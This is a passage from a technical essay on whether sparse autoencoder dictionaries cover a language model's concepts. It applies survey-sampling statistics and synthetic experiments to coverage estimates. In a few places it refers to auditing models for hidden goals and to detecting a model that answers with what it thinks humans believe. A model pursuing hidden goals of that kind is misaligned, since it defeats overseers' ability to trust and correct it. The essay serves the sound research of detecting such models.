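- The model may not represent it as a direction at any layer. Till's tentative example is whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first.
- The concept may consist of many basic units, more than the sparse probe may use.

In each case a dense probe could still fall back on weaker signals. Till concludes that the scores should not greatly change anyone's view of SAEs for work in which investigators do not know beforehand what they are looking for. An unidentified commenter replied that the results are indeed not very important for someone who wants only unsupervised discovery, but still considered them bad news, because a dictionary that faithfully captured the model's concepts but not the ones people want would be much less useful in practice.

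The strength of this argument depends on how often a good dictionary would lose to dense probes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good dictionary loses on 80% of concepts and a poor one on 95%. Someone who initially thought a dictionary was 50% likely to be poor would raise that to 54% after one loss. Many independent losses would be stronger evidence, but nobody has an ideal dictionary from which to measure the true rate for a good one.

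Researchers can check whether Till's reasons apply to a particular failure by repeating the test at every layer, which the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries make easier, and by giving the sparse probe more latents. For harmful intent, the dense probe was nearly perfect, which suggests that the layer was not the problem. Extra latents helped mainly on familiar prompts.

The thought experiment also assumes one correct list of basic concepts. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether any such list exists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that it does under strong assumptions. If every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a suitable list, and the concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer active entries per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K entries on some inputs. Real activations fit these assumptions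 only roughly, if at all. Without a single correct list, two equally good dictionaries could contain different concepts, and the coverage of unknown concepts would depend on which list one chose as the standard.

### Near neighbors of human concepts

In the thread where Marks posted the exchange with Nanda, another reader suggested that the model might have a concept close but not identical to harmful intent. The reader called it "schmarmful intent" and imagined a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's labels. A dictionary that found this concept exactly would still seem slightly wrong when judged by human labels.

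The reader compared investigators to a general with foreign recruits. To predict what the recruits will do, the general needs to understand their idea of honor, even if it differs from the general's own. Investigators who want to predict a model's behavior may likewise need the model's concept more than the human one. The reader therefore proposed testing whether SAEs help to predict the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

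But a correlation of 0.98 is too high to explain the actual result. If half the prompts were harmful and the model's concept were present in half of them, the two would agree on 99% of prompts, and a single good latent would have fitted the training examples almost perfectly. To explain the result, the model's concept would have to be further from the human one, or differ from it mainly on odd prompts such as jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues found that, after extra training on conversations, the best single latent sometimes came close to the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts. That finding is equally consistent with a latent for a near neighbor of harmful intent and a flawed latent for harmful intent itself. Human labels alone cannot separate these possibilities, but the test the reader proposed might.

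### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues use their distinction between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs to explain the mixed record of SAEs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- The negative results come from probing, steering and unlearning, in which a known concept is the input.
- The successes come from tasks in which concepts are the output, such as finding out what makes people click on headlines.
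- When the concept is known, researchers have good alternatives, such as dense probes and prompting.
- The alternatives are worse at listing candidate concepts when researchers do not know what to look for.
- So negative results with known concepts should not discourage people from using SAEs to find unknown ones.

They add that unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for detection, because researchers can check a suggested concept directly and then no longer need the latent.

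The argument gives good reason to think that SAEs have a comparative advantage in listing candidates, but it does not show that they cover unknown concepts any better than known ones. A dictionary with the same coverage of both can look better on unknown concepts only because the alternative methods do worse there. Suppose a dictionary recovers 40% of each kind. It looks poor on known concepts if dense probes succeed on 95% of them, but excellent on unknown concepts if the best alternative method proposes only 20% of them.

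The advantage may also be smaller than the successes suggest. Marks lists cases in which simple methods worked well for discovery too. In one exercise, investigators searched for a model's hidden goal, and semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, was a good baseline.

Checking the discoveries afterwards doesn't show what the dictionary missed either. If researchers test ten proposed concepts and confirm all ten, the dictionary may have found ten out of 12 relevant concepts or ten out of 1,000. Unreliable latents can cause some of these omissions. In the headline work, researchers selected the latents that predicted clicks before describing them. A latent that fired on only a third of the surprising headlines would predict clicks less well than one that fired on all of them, and might not be selected.

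Omissions matter more for some purposes than for others. Ten good hypotheses can be very useful to a social scientist, even if hundreds more are missed. An auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no hidden goal needs a nearly complete list. Marks suggests that many people valued SAEs as a step toward "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's internals. He agrees that those people have good reason to think SAEs have underperformed.

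The division into known and unknown concepts also leaves out a case that Marks considers more important than discovery. Sometimes people can name a concept but cannot collect data that isolate it, so they cannot train an ordinary probe for it. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that distinguish a model giving the answer it believes from a model giving the answer it thinks the human believes. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to cases like this one.

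### Three different failures

Much of the disagreement comes from using "failure" to mean three different things. The mildest is when a probe built on the dictionary does worse than another method. The other method usually needs labels, so it can't be used for an unknown concept, and the probe's worse performance implies little about how well the dictionary helps discover such concepts.

A dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept that the model represents, including when it splits the concept across many latents. This failure directly affects coverage. *AlignSAE* (2025) measures this splitting with an effective number of latents, which is 100 for a concept spread evenly over 100 latents. For six labeled relations, the effective number in an ordinary SAE ranged from hundreds to thousands. According to one explanation, from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026),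 some concepts lie along curved surfaces in activation space, so each latent covers only a patch. The paper attributes many of the negative findings about SAEs to this mismatch between single directions and curved concepts.

When a dictionary splits a concept across several latents, researchers can use labels to put it back together. Klotz and colleagues found that matching groups of latents to annotated concepts consistently worked better than matching single latents. Without labels, researchers don't know which latents belong together, so splitting may make unknown concepts harder to discover than one would expect from group scores on labeled concepts.

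Finally, the model may lack the concept, in which case the dictionary has missed nothing. A successful dense probe does not rule this out. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed points from a square through a random mapping and then an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly. But the coordinates accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's features, compared with 99% in a network trained to represent them.

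That result shows that a concept can be readable from activations without being one of the main things they represent. But a concept that is present in few inputs would account for little of the variation in activations even if the model treated it as a unit, so the comparison cannot show whether the model does this for most of the concepts in SAE tests. Kutluozen and colleagues also check whether probes generalize to new conditions. The dense probe for harmful intent did, which is some evidence that the model has that concept or a closely related one. The evidence is not conclusive, because very wide untrained networks did nearly as well.

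Smith and colleagues list four possible explanations for the harmful-intent result and guess that several apply at once. The explanations have different consequences for discovery:

| Possible explanation | Kind of failure | Consequence for unknown concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's own concepts | The model lacks the concept as a unit | None for coverage of the model's own concepts |
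| The SAE learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | The dictionary has only flawed latents | Similar flaws could make unknown concepts hard to notice or describe |
| Some relevant concepts are missing from the dictionary | The dictionary has no latent | Unknown concepts may be missing too |
| The dictionary represents misleading patterns as well as useful ones | The sparse probe loses to a baseline | Possibly helpful, since a misleading pattern can itself be a discovery |

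A coverage estimate can change considerably depending on whether misses are attributed to the dictionary or to the model. Suppose a list has 100 concepts and a dictionary recovers 60 of them. If the model represents all 100, coverage is 60%. If the model does not represent 25 of the missed concepts, the dictionary has recovered 60 out of 75, or 80%. Evaluators cannot yet reliably tell these cases apart, because the obvious check is a dense probe, which can succeed whether or not the model represents the concept.

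## Sampling assumptions that would justify the inference

Even if evaluators could tell a dictionary's misses apart from concepts the model lacks, and so knew exactly which concepts on their list the dictionary recovers, they would still need a reason to think that unlisted concepts resemble the listed ones. Pollsters have the same problem when they predict an election from the people who answer their questions, and statisticians have worked out in some detail which assumptions support which conclusions.

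Suppose a model has 10,000 concepts, 1,000 common and 9,000 rare, and a dictionary recovers 80% of the common ones and 20% of the rare ones. It recovers 800 + 1,800 = 2,600 concepts, so its true coverage is 26%. The evaluators cannot see this figure. They have 100 labeled concepts, 90 common and 10 rare, because people mostly label things they come across often. If the dictionary recovers these at the same rates as other common and rare concepts, it recovers 72 common and 2 rare ones, and its score is 74%.

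### How the gap arises

Give each concept two numbers. Let r be 1 if the dictionary recovers the concept and 0 if it does not, and let p be the chance that someone puts the concept on the list. True coverage is the mean of r. Concepts enter the list in proportion to p, so on average

labeled coverage = mean(p·r) / mean(p).

By definition, the covariance of p and r is

Cov(p, r) = mean(p·r) − mean(p) · mean(r).

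Dividing this by mean(p) turns the right-hand side into labeled coverage minus true coverage, so

labeled coverage − true coverage = Cov(p, r) / mean(p).

In the example, p is 0.09 for a common concept (90 out of 1,000) and about 0.0011 for a rare one (10 out of 9,000), and its mean over all 10,000 concepts is 0.01. The mean of p·r is 0.0074, so the covariance is 0.0074 − 0.01 × 0.26 = 0.0048. Dividing the covariance by the mean of p gives 0.0048 / 0.01 = 0.48, which is the 48-point gap between 74% and 26%.

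Meng (2018) derives an exact version in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replacing p with 1 for each item in the sample and 0 for every other item. This version is pure algebra, so it holds for any list, however people compiled it. When p is instead each item's chance of being in the sample, the formula approximates the average result for lists compiled in the same way.

The gap is positive when people tend to label the concepts that the dictionary tends to recover, so the score overstates the dictionary's coverage. It is negative when evaluators seek out concepts that are hard to recover. It is zero if every concept has the same chance of being on the list, or if the dictionary recovers all concepts equally well. For a dictionary that recovered everything or nothing, even a list of one concept would give the right answer. Small differences in recovery cause only small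 errors. If the dictionary recovered 30% of common concepts and 25% of rare ones, the same lopsided list would be off by only four points.

Meng also rewrites the gap as a product of three factors:

gap = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample, f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. In the example, f is 0.01, σ is 0.44 and ρ is 0.11. With such a short list, ρ could not exceed 0.17 even if the dictionary had recovered every concept on it, so a correlation of 0.11 is not negligible.

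Correlations much smaller than this can make a large survey very inaccurate. Using data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. By the same measure, an estimate from the list of 100 concepts is slightly less accurate than an estimate from one concept drawn at random.

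A longer list compiled in the same way would not make the score more accurate. With 900 common and 100 rare concepts, the score would still be 74%, but the usual 95% interval would shrink from 65–82% to 71–77%, even further from including 26%. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from the list alone, because every concept on it is labeled. Pollsters can calculate theirs after the votes are counted. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) does this state by state for a poll of the 2024 US election. As its title suggests, matching the sample to the population did not remove the bias. For dictionaries, the closest equivalent to an election result is an artificial model in which researchers planted all the concepts.

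The identity also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. It accounts for errors that come from the choice of concepts, but not for errors in judging them. AxBench's score of 0.695 was low mainly because descriptions pointed to the wrong latents, and correcting for sampling would not have fixed that.

### Random sampling and exchangeability

Random sampling is the strongest assumption. It gives every concept the same p, so the covariance is zero on average for any dictionary and any criterion of recovery. A random list of 100 concepts would contain about 10 common and 90 rare ones, and its score would usually fall within nine percentage points of 26%.

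But evaluators cannot draw concepts at random without a full list of the trained model's concepts. AxBench sampled its concepts from descriptions of latents, so p depended directly on r and was close to zero for any concept without a latent.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption that allows any method of choosing concepts, provided that labeled and unlabeled concepts do not differ systematically in how likely the dictionary is to recover them. The score of 74% would then also hold for the unlabeled concepts, apart from chance error. The argument from a shared training loss relies on this assumption.

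Random sampling describes how the list was chosen, so it supports inference from any measurement made on the list. Exchangeability has to be assumed separately for each outcome, because it can hold for one criterion and fail for another. For instance, labeled and unlabeled concepts might be equally likely to have a latent pointing in the right direction, while the labeled ones are more likely to have a latent that fires cleanly. Meng makes the general point that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

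Exchangeability is closely related to an assumption that economists and statisticians know as data being "missing at random". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers that assumption rarely credible when researchers have only observed a population, and thinks an ideal randomized experiment may be the only setting where scientists agree it holds. For concepts, the main reason to doubt it is that labels and latents both tend to cover common topics more than rare ones.

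### Exchangeability within strata

Evaluators who know why their list is lopsided can try to correct for it. They divide the concepts into strata, such as common and rare, and assume exchangeability only within each stratum. Then

coverage = Σ (stratum's share of all concepts) × (coverage of its labeled concepts).

In the example, this gives 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 26%, which is correct. Survey statisticians call the method poststratification, and pollsters use it when graduates are overrepresented in a poll. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the general formula and notes that the data cannot refute the assumption behind it.

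The correct answer is based on very little evidence. Ten rare concepts carry nine-tenths of the weight, and the dictionary recovered two of them. An exact 95% confidence interval for two successes out of ten is 2.5% to 56%, which puts overall coverage anywhere between about 10% and 58%. Recovering one more rare concept would have raised the estimate by nine percentage points, whereas recovering one more common concept would have raised it by about a tenth of a point.

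Kish's effective sample size, a standard measure, equates the reweighted list to about 12 equally weighted concepts. Even that figure is optimistic if some selection bias remains. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that Kish's measure reflects the extra variance from unequal weights but not any remaining bias.

A list of 10 common and 90 rare concepts would do much better, with the same calculation giving roughly 18% to 34%. Anyone labeling a few more concepts would therefore gain more from rare ones, although examples of them are harder to find.

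The correction also requires knowing how many concepts belong to each stratum. The invented model is defined to have nine rare concepts for every common one, but an evaluator of a real model would have to guess or estimate the ratio, perhaps by comparing what two dictionaries find. If the evaluator believed that 70% of concepts were rare, the corrected estimate would be 38%.

Strata can also be too coarse. Suppose the dictionary recovers 35% of the more familiar half of the rare concepts and 5% of the more obscure half, which still averages 20%. People who label rare concepts probably label the familiar ones. If all 10 labeled rare concepts came from that half, reweighting would give about 40% instead of 26%, and nothing on the list would reveal the error. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes this situation in terms that trace back to the statistician Donald Rubin: selection bias exists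 when the chance of recording a value varies with the values that are missing. Finer strata help if evaluators know what to divide by. Candidates include firing frequency, how abstract a concept is, and whether it is tied to a particular word.

Applying results from one population to another requires a further assumption. Suppose an auditor cares about a specialized field in which 95% of the concepts are rare. Using the same two recovery rates, the auditor would predict 23% coverage. This prediction is reliable only if the rates are the same in that field, and they may not be. The dictionaries in the harmful-intent test did better after extra training on conversations, so a rate measured on concepts from general text could easily be wrong for concepts from chats. Economists call this a question of external validity, and Manski notes that even an ideal randomized experiment has no special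 advantage in answering it.

Finally, every stratum needs some labeled concepts. Model-native concepts violate this overlap condition by definition. Reweighting can increase the influence of 10 rare concepts, but it cannot correct for a stratum that has no labeled concepts.

### When only the direction of the bias is known

Evaluators may be able to say whether labeled or unlabeled concepts are easier to recover on average, even if they can't say by how much. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) studies assumptions of this kind, which require one average to be at least as large as another rather than equal to it. Because the assumption concerns only averages, some unlabeled concepts may still be easier to recover than some labeled ones.

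How much evaluators can conclude depends on both the direction and the score:

| Assumption | Dictionary recovers 20% of the list | Dictionary recovers 90% of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled concepts are at least as easy as the rest | It recovers at most 20% of the rest | It recovers at most 90% of the rest |
| Labeled concepts are at least as hard as the rest | It recovers at least 20% of the rest | It recovers at least 90% of the rest |

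If labeled concepts are at least as easy for the dictionary to capture as unknown ones, the share of labeled concepts it misses is a lower bound on the share of unknown concepts it misses. Failures on labeled concepts are therefore strong evidence of gaps elsewhere, but successes are almost no evidence of good coverage. In the example, the dictionary missed 26% of the list, so it must miss at least 26% of the other 9,900 concepts. The bound is loose here, since the dictionary actually misses about 74% of them.

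If labeled concepts are harder for a sparse dictionary to capture than unknown ones, a dictionary that covers the labeled concepts well should also cover the unknown ones well. If it covers the labeled concepts poorly, its coverage of the unknown ones remains uncertain.

The direction of the bias probably varies from list to list. Common topics, such as professions and programming languages, are likely to be easier than average, as are the Stack Exchange tags that passed a filter for good latents. Harmful intent could be harder than average if the model does not represent it as a single concept. A list can also mix easy and hard concepts. The 113 datasets include two-word phrases that a latent could pick up easily and questions about whether a headline ran on the front page. An average over such a list has no obvious direction of bias, so evaluators would do better to sort the concepts first.

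Two lists with opposite biases can bound coverage from both sides. In the example, the mixed list is easier than average and gives an upper bound of 74%. A second list, made up entirely of rare concepts, would be harder than average and give a lower bound of about 20%. Ignoring sampling error, true coverage lies between the two. Manski describes the same operation for medical data. If several groups of patients share one survival rate, and each group's data limit it to a range, the rate must lie where all the ranges overlap.

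### What remains without assumptions

If we assume nothing about the unlabeled concepts, the dictionary might recover all of them or none. In the example, it recovered 74 labeled concepts and 9,900 are unlabeled, so its coverage is between 74 and 9,974 out of 10,000, or 0.7% to 99.7%. The width of this range equals the share of concepts with no observed outcome, as Manski shows for missing data in general.

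A range like this has no practical use, and some statisticians have said the same of worst-case methods generally. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should start from such bounds and add assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one contributes to the conclusion. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

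Evaluators can make different assumptions about different kinds of concepts. Suppose the invented model also has 5,000 model-native concepts, for a total of 15,000. The evaluators assume exchangeability within the common and rare strata, but nothing about the model-native concepts. The dictionary recovers 2,600 concepts of the kinds people can name, and between none and all of the 5,000 model-native concepts. Coverage is therefore between 2,600/15,000 and 7,600/15,000, or about 17% to 51%.

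More labels cannot narrow that range, because none of them would be for a model-native concept. They could reduce the separate uncertainty from having only 10 rare concepts on the list. Including that uncertainty widens the range to about 7% to 72%. Manski insists on keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate because a larger sample reduces only one of them.

A one-sided assumption narrows the range. If model-native concepts are no easier to recover than rare nameable ones, the dictionary recovers at most 20% of them, and coverage is between 17% and 24%. If they are no harder to recover, coverage is between 24% and 51%. People who think model-native concepts are obscure and complicated will prefer the lower range, and people who think dictionaries find a model's own units more readily than human categories will prefer the upper one, but labeled concepts can't settle which view is right.

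Evaluators could also exclude model-native concepts and report 26% for nameable concepts alone. That figure is legitimate if readers understand what it covers. Manski criticizes economists for a similar substitution, estimating a quantity nobody needs just because they can estimate it precisely. Here the substitution would leave out some of the concepts for which people most want an unsupervised method.

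### Concepts as a sample

Evaluators can make a score more precise by collecting more texts for each concept or rerunning the test, but neither adds any concepts to the sample. For years, psychologists made a similar mistake by treating results for the words they tested as results for words in general. Herbert Clark named this mistake in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose an experimenter finds that people read 20 particular nouns faster than 20 particular verbs. Testing more people makes it more certain that people read these nouns faster than these verbs. To conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, the experimenter must also treat the words as a sample, and allow for how much reading times vary from noun to noun and from verb to verb.

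Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that tests that allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would object to a brain-imaging study comparing five very different people with five others, yet many accept stimulus samples that small. SAEBench's sparse-probing test uses a similarly small sample of five datasets.

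The same issue applies to Chanin's estimate that a difference of 0.004 is reliable on the 113 datasets. That estimate is about whether a result would recur on the same datasets. The uncertainty is much larger for a claim about concepts in general. Even if the 113 datasets were a random sample of independent concepts and a dictionary recovered half of them, the 95% interval for the share of all concepts it recovers would run from about 41% to 59%.

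Comparing dictionaries is safer than relying on absolute scores. In *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argue that psychologists had misunderstood Clark's point. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary of their discussion, carefully matching the words across conditions greatly reduces the problem. Two dictionaries tested on the same list have perfectly matched concepts, and an easy list raises both scores. The comparison can still mislead if one design does especially well on the kind of concept people label.

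Related concepts add less information than their number suggests. Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, give an example with 28 measurements from four people. For a question about people, the sample size is four, and an analysis that uses 28 will be far too confident. Concepts also come in families, like the three datasets on New York boroughs. If a list contains families of m concepts, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of c, then n concepts are worth about

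n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. Suppose the 10 rare concepts in the example are five kinds of moss and five Byzantine emperors, and c is 0.5. They are then worth 10/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about three, independent concepts. Three observations say almost nothing about a share: one success in three is compatible with anything from 1% to 91%.

Methods that treat concepts as a sample widen the interval without moving its center. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, a tutorial for psychologists, treats the stimuli in an experiment as a random sample of those the experimenter could have used. If the labeled concepts are not a random sample, the covariance between p and r remains, and the wider interval may still be centered on the wrong value.

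### Which concepts make up the population

All of these calculations assume that concepts can be counted. Unlike voters, concepts can be split almost at will. "Dog" can be one concept or 300 breeds. Suppose someone divides each of the 1,000 common concepts in the example into 10 subtypes, and the dictionary recovers 80% of the subtypes too. There are now 10,000 common concepts and 9,000 rare ones, and coverage has risen from 26% to 52% without any change to the dictionary. Dividing the rare concepts in the same way instead would lower coverage to 21%.

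Without an agreed list of basic concepts, evaluators can define the population by a rule, provided they choose the rule before they see the scores. They might use every noun in a given English dictionary, or every latent in a much larger sparse autoencoder. The coverage figure then applies to that population. Whether it also transports to the concepts the model uses depends, again, on whether the population resembles them.

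Evaluators also have to decide how much each concept counts. Counting every concept once gives 26%, but they could instead weight concepts by firing frequency. Suppose each common concept fires 81 times as often as each rare one. The weighted coverage is then

(81 × 800 + 1,800) / (81 × 1,000 + 9,000) = 74%,

exactly the score on the original list. The figures agree because a common concept was also 81 times as likely as a rare one to be on the list. Whenever people label concepts in proportion to how often they occur, the plain score is an unbiased answer to a question about frequency-weighted coverage. The evaluators' 74% was a bad estimate of the share of concepts that the dictionary recovers, and a good estimate of the share of concept occurrences that involve a recovered concept.

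Frequency weights also keep coverage the same when someone splits a concept into subtypes that do not overlap. The subtypes' frequencies add up to the original frequency, so the weighted coverage does not change as long as the dictionary recovers the subtypes at the same rate as the whole concept. These weights suit people who want to explain most of what a model does on ordinary text, but they are a poor choice for people who hope to discover something unusual, because the concepts that are hardest to find by other means get almost no weight.

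For an auditor, weighting concepts by consequence makes more sense. Suppose five rare concepts would each reveal that a model has a hidden goal, and the dictionary has a 20% chance of recovering each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the five are so closely related that the dictionary recovers all or none, that chance is 80%. Expected coverage by count is 20% in both cases, so an auditor who needs to find only one of these concepts would have to know how the misses cluster as well as how many there are.

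## Theory and synthetic data in which every concept is known

Researchers can build artificial activations by adding up directions they chose themselves, then train a dictionary on them. Because they planted every concept, they know which ones the dictionary missed, and they can easily work out what an evaluator with only a biased list of concepts would have concluded. The theory behind these experiments also predicts which concepts a dictionary should miss, at least under simple assumptions.

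### Which concepts the best dictionary keeps

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating latents. Suppose concept i is present in a share pᵢ of inputs and the dictionary spends nᵢ latents on it. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the loss each time the concept occurs. If every latent serves only one concept and the concepts do not overlap, the average loss is

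p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

The best dictionary with N latents makes this sum as small as possible while n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N.

In the simplest case, each concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. A concept with no latent adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs. A concept with one latent is reconstructed perfectly and adds only the sparsity penalty λ, and more latents for the same concept don't reduce the loss further. A latent for concept i, which occurs with probability pᵢ, therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best dictionary of N latents gives one to each of the N most frequent concepts and none to the rest.

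Under this strict ordering, a dictionary that missed a concept present in one input in 1,000 must also have missed every rarer concept. Finding that concept in the dictionary, however, would not show whether the dictionary had learned any rarer ones. Suppose there are 10,000 concepts and 2,000 latents. An evaluator who tested only concepts from the 1,000 most frequent would report 100% coverage, when the true figure is 20%.

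The result changes when some concepts form continuous families, such as colors or days of the year. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle. As the SAEs used more latents to cover the circle, each latent fired on a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly, even with dozens of latents. Another latent for a common family may therefore reduce the loss more than the first latent for a rare concept.

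To see when this matters, assume that the concept at rank i has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on every concept falls as n^−β when it gets n latents. A large α means that frequencies fall steeply. A small β means that families keep absorbing latents with only slow improvement. At the optimum, moving one latent between concepts gains nothing, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

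If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of concepts found per latent shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows.

In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most frequent concept a family and set α to 0.5. With β much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. A hand calculation gives a similar figure. At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same to the family as to a new concept, so

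β · n^−(1+β) = D^−1.5,

where n is the number of latents on the family and D the number of other concepts found. With β = 0.05 and n + D equal to 100 million, D is about 2.9 million. The other 97 million latents all describe one family. An evaluator with a list of common concepts would notice nothing wrong, and the size of the dictionary would be a very poor guide to its coverage.

Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they let a family's strength vary between inputs, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They also measured how latents' firing frequencies fall with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The exponents were −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, by their definition the exponent is −(1 + α), so α would be negative and the dictionaries would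 be in the harmless regime. Latents' frequencies also may not match those of the underlying concepts.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved that small dictionaries recover the most prevalent concepts. Their theorem allows concept directions to overlap, but its guarantee is weaker than the strict ordering. It covers a concept only if the concept's frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all concepts ranked beyond m, the number of latents in the dictionary. If the frequency of the concept at rank i falls as 1/i², that combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the guarantee reaches only to about rank √m, or on the order of 1,000 concepts for a dictionary of a million latents. The theorem doesn't imply that the dictionary misses the others, and in simulations with known concepts, the researchers found that SAEs recovered many more than the guarantee requires.

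### Dictionaries with enough latents that still miss most concepts

The allocation model describes the best possible dictionary, but training may not find it. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each sample contained about 20 directions on average, at slightly varying strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per sample, so each dictionary had room for every concept. A concept again counted as recovered at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

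When all concepts were equally frequent, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents on every sample, recovered 99.9% of the concepts. BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit to a whole batch of samples, recovered three out of 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for other ways of reconstructing the activations.

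The three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK's three recovered concepts account for only about 0.1% of the variance, so nearly all of its reconstruction came from latents that matched no planted concept. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different sets of about 20 can approximate the same vector.

In a more realistic version, concept frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. Matryoshka did slightly better than the others on concepts of medium frequency, but missed some of the most common ones.

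Since the frequencies are known, we can calculate what an evaluator would have reported. The right-hand column below shows this result for an evaluator who lists concepts in proportion to how often they occur. We assume the dictionary recovered exactly the most frequent concepts, which is close to what Korznikov and colleagues found.

| Frequencies | SAE design | True coverage | Expected score on the biased list |
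|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | BatchTopK | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Equal | TopK | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Realistic | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7–9% | 50–59% |
| Realistic | TopK | 43% | 99% |

When concepts are equally frequent, a preference for common concepts cannot bias the list. The covariance between listing and recovery is zero, so even a short list gives roughly the right answer. A list of 100 concepts would most likely contain none of the three that BatchTopK recovered, and the evaluator would correctly conclude that the dictionary had missed almost every concept. However, a list built from the dictionary's own latents could still favor those three.

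When a dictionary misses rare concepts more often than common ones, a list of common concepts overstates its coverage. On such a list, TopK's dictionary looks nearly perfect, although it missed more than half of all concepts. For the other designs, the misses on the list give a valid lower bound of 41–50% on the share of concepts missed, but the true share was 91–93%.

A score of 50% on the listed concepts could come from a dictionary that recovers half of all concepts regardless of frequency, or from one that recovers only the most frequent 7%. Checking which listed concepts were missed would help an evaluator tell these cases apart. In the second case, the dictionary would recover the listed concepts that occur in more than about one sample in 32 and miss the rarer ones.

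Evaluators who know the concepts' frequencies can also correct the score. Suppose they divide the realistic range into four bands of equal width on the logarithmic scale, which contain equal numbers of concepts, and label 25 concepts from each. TopK's dictionary would recover all of the most frequent band, about 72% of the next and none of the other two, for an average of 43%. The correction fails if the list includes no concepts rarer than one sample in 1,000. TopK's dictionary would recover every concept on that list, and evaluators could not tell from it that the dictionary had missed almost everything rarer.

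These percentages may not carry over to real dictionaries, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions is unusually crowded. Recovery also depends on training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes tests with 16,384 planted concepts in 768 dimensions, an equal number of latents, and the concepts sorted into five groups by frequency. Changes to the training of standard SAEs, such as reviving inactive latents and retuning sparsity, substantially improved recovery, including among the rarest concepts. A method called BeFOND did better still in every group. The tests compared whole training recipes, so they don't show how much each change contributed. They do show that how much worse a dictionary recovers rare concepts depends partly on how it was trained, so an evaluator who measured this gap on one dictionary couldn't assume that it holds for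 another.

### Exceptions to the frequency order

Several results show that recovery depends on other properties of a concept besides its frequency, so evaluators can't simply place every concept on a frequency scale and look for the point where recovery stops. Some of these properties can make a labeled list look harder to recover than the rest of the population.

Whether a dictionary recovers a concept depends partly on how strongly the concept appears. Leaving out a concept adds roughly its frequency times its squared strength to the squared reconstruction error. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes an experiment with four groups of planted concepts. Concepts in one group appear in 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1.0, and those in another appear in 20% of samples with a typical strength of 0.2. Leaving out one of the rare, strong concepts adds about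 0.02 × 1.0² = 0.02 to the error, compared with 0.20 × 0.2² = 0.008 for a common, weak one. The paper predicts that the rare, strong concepts would dominate the selection of latents in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. A rare unknown concept could therefore be easy to recover if it is strong when it occurs.

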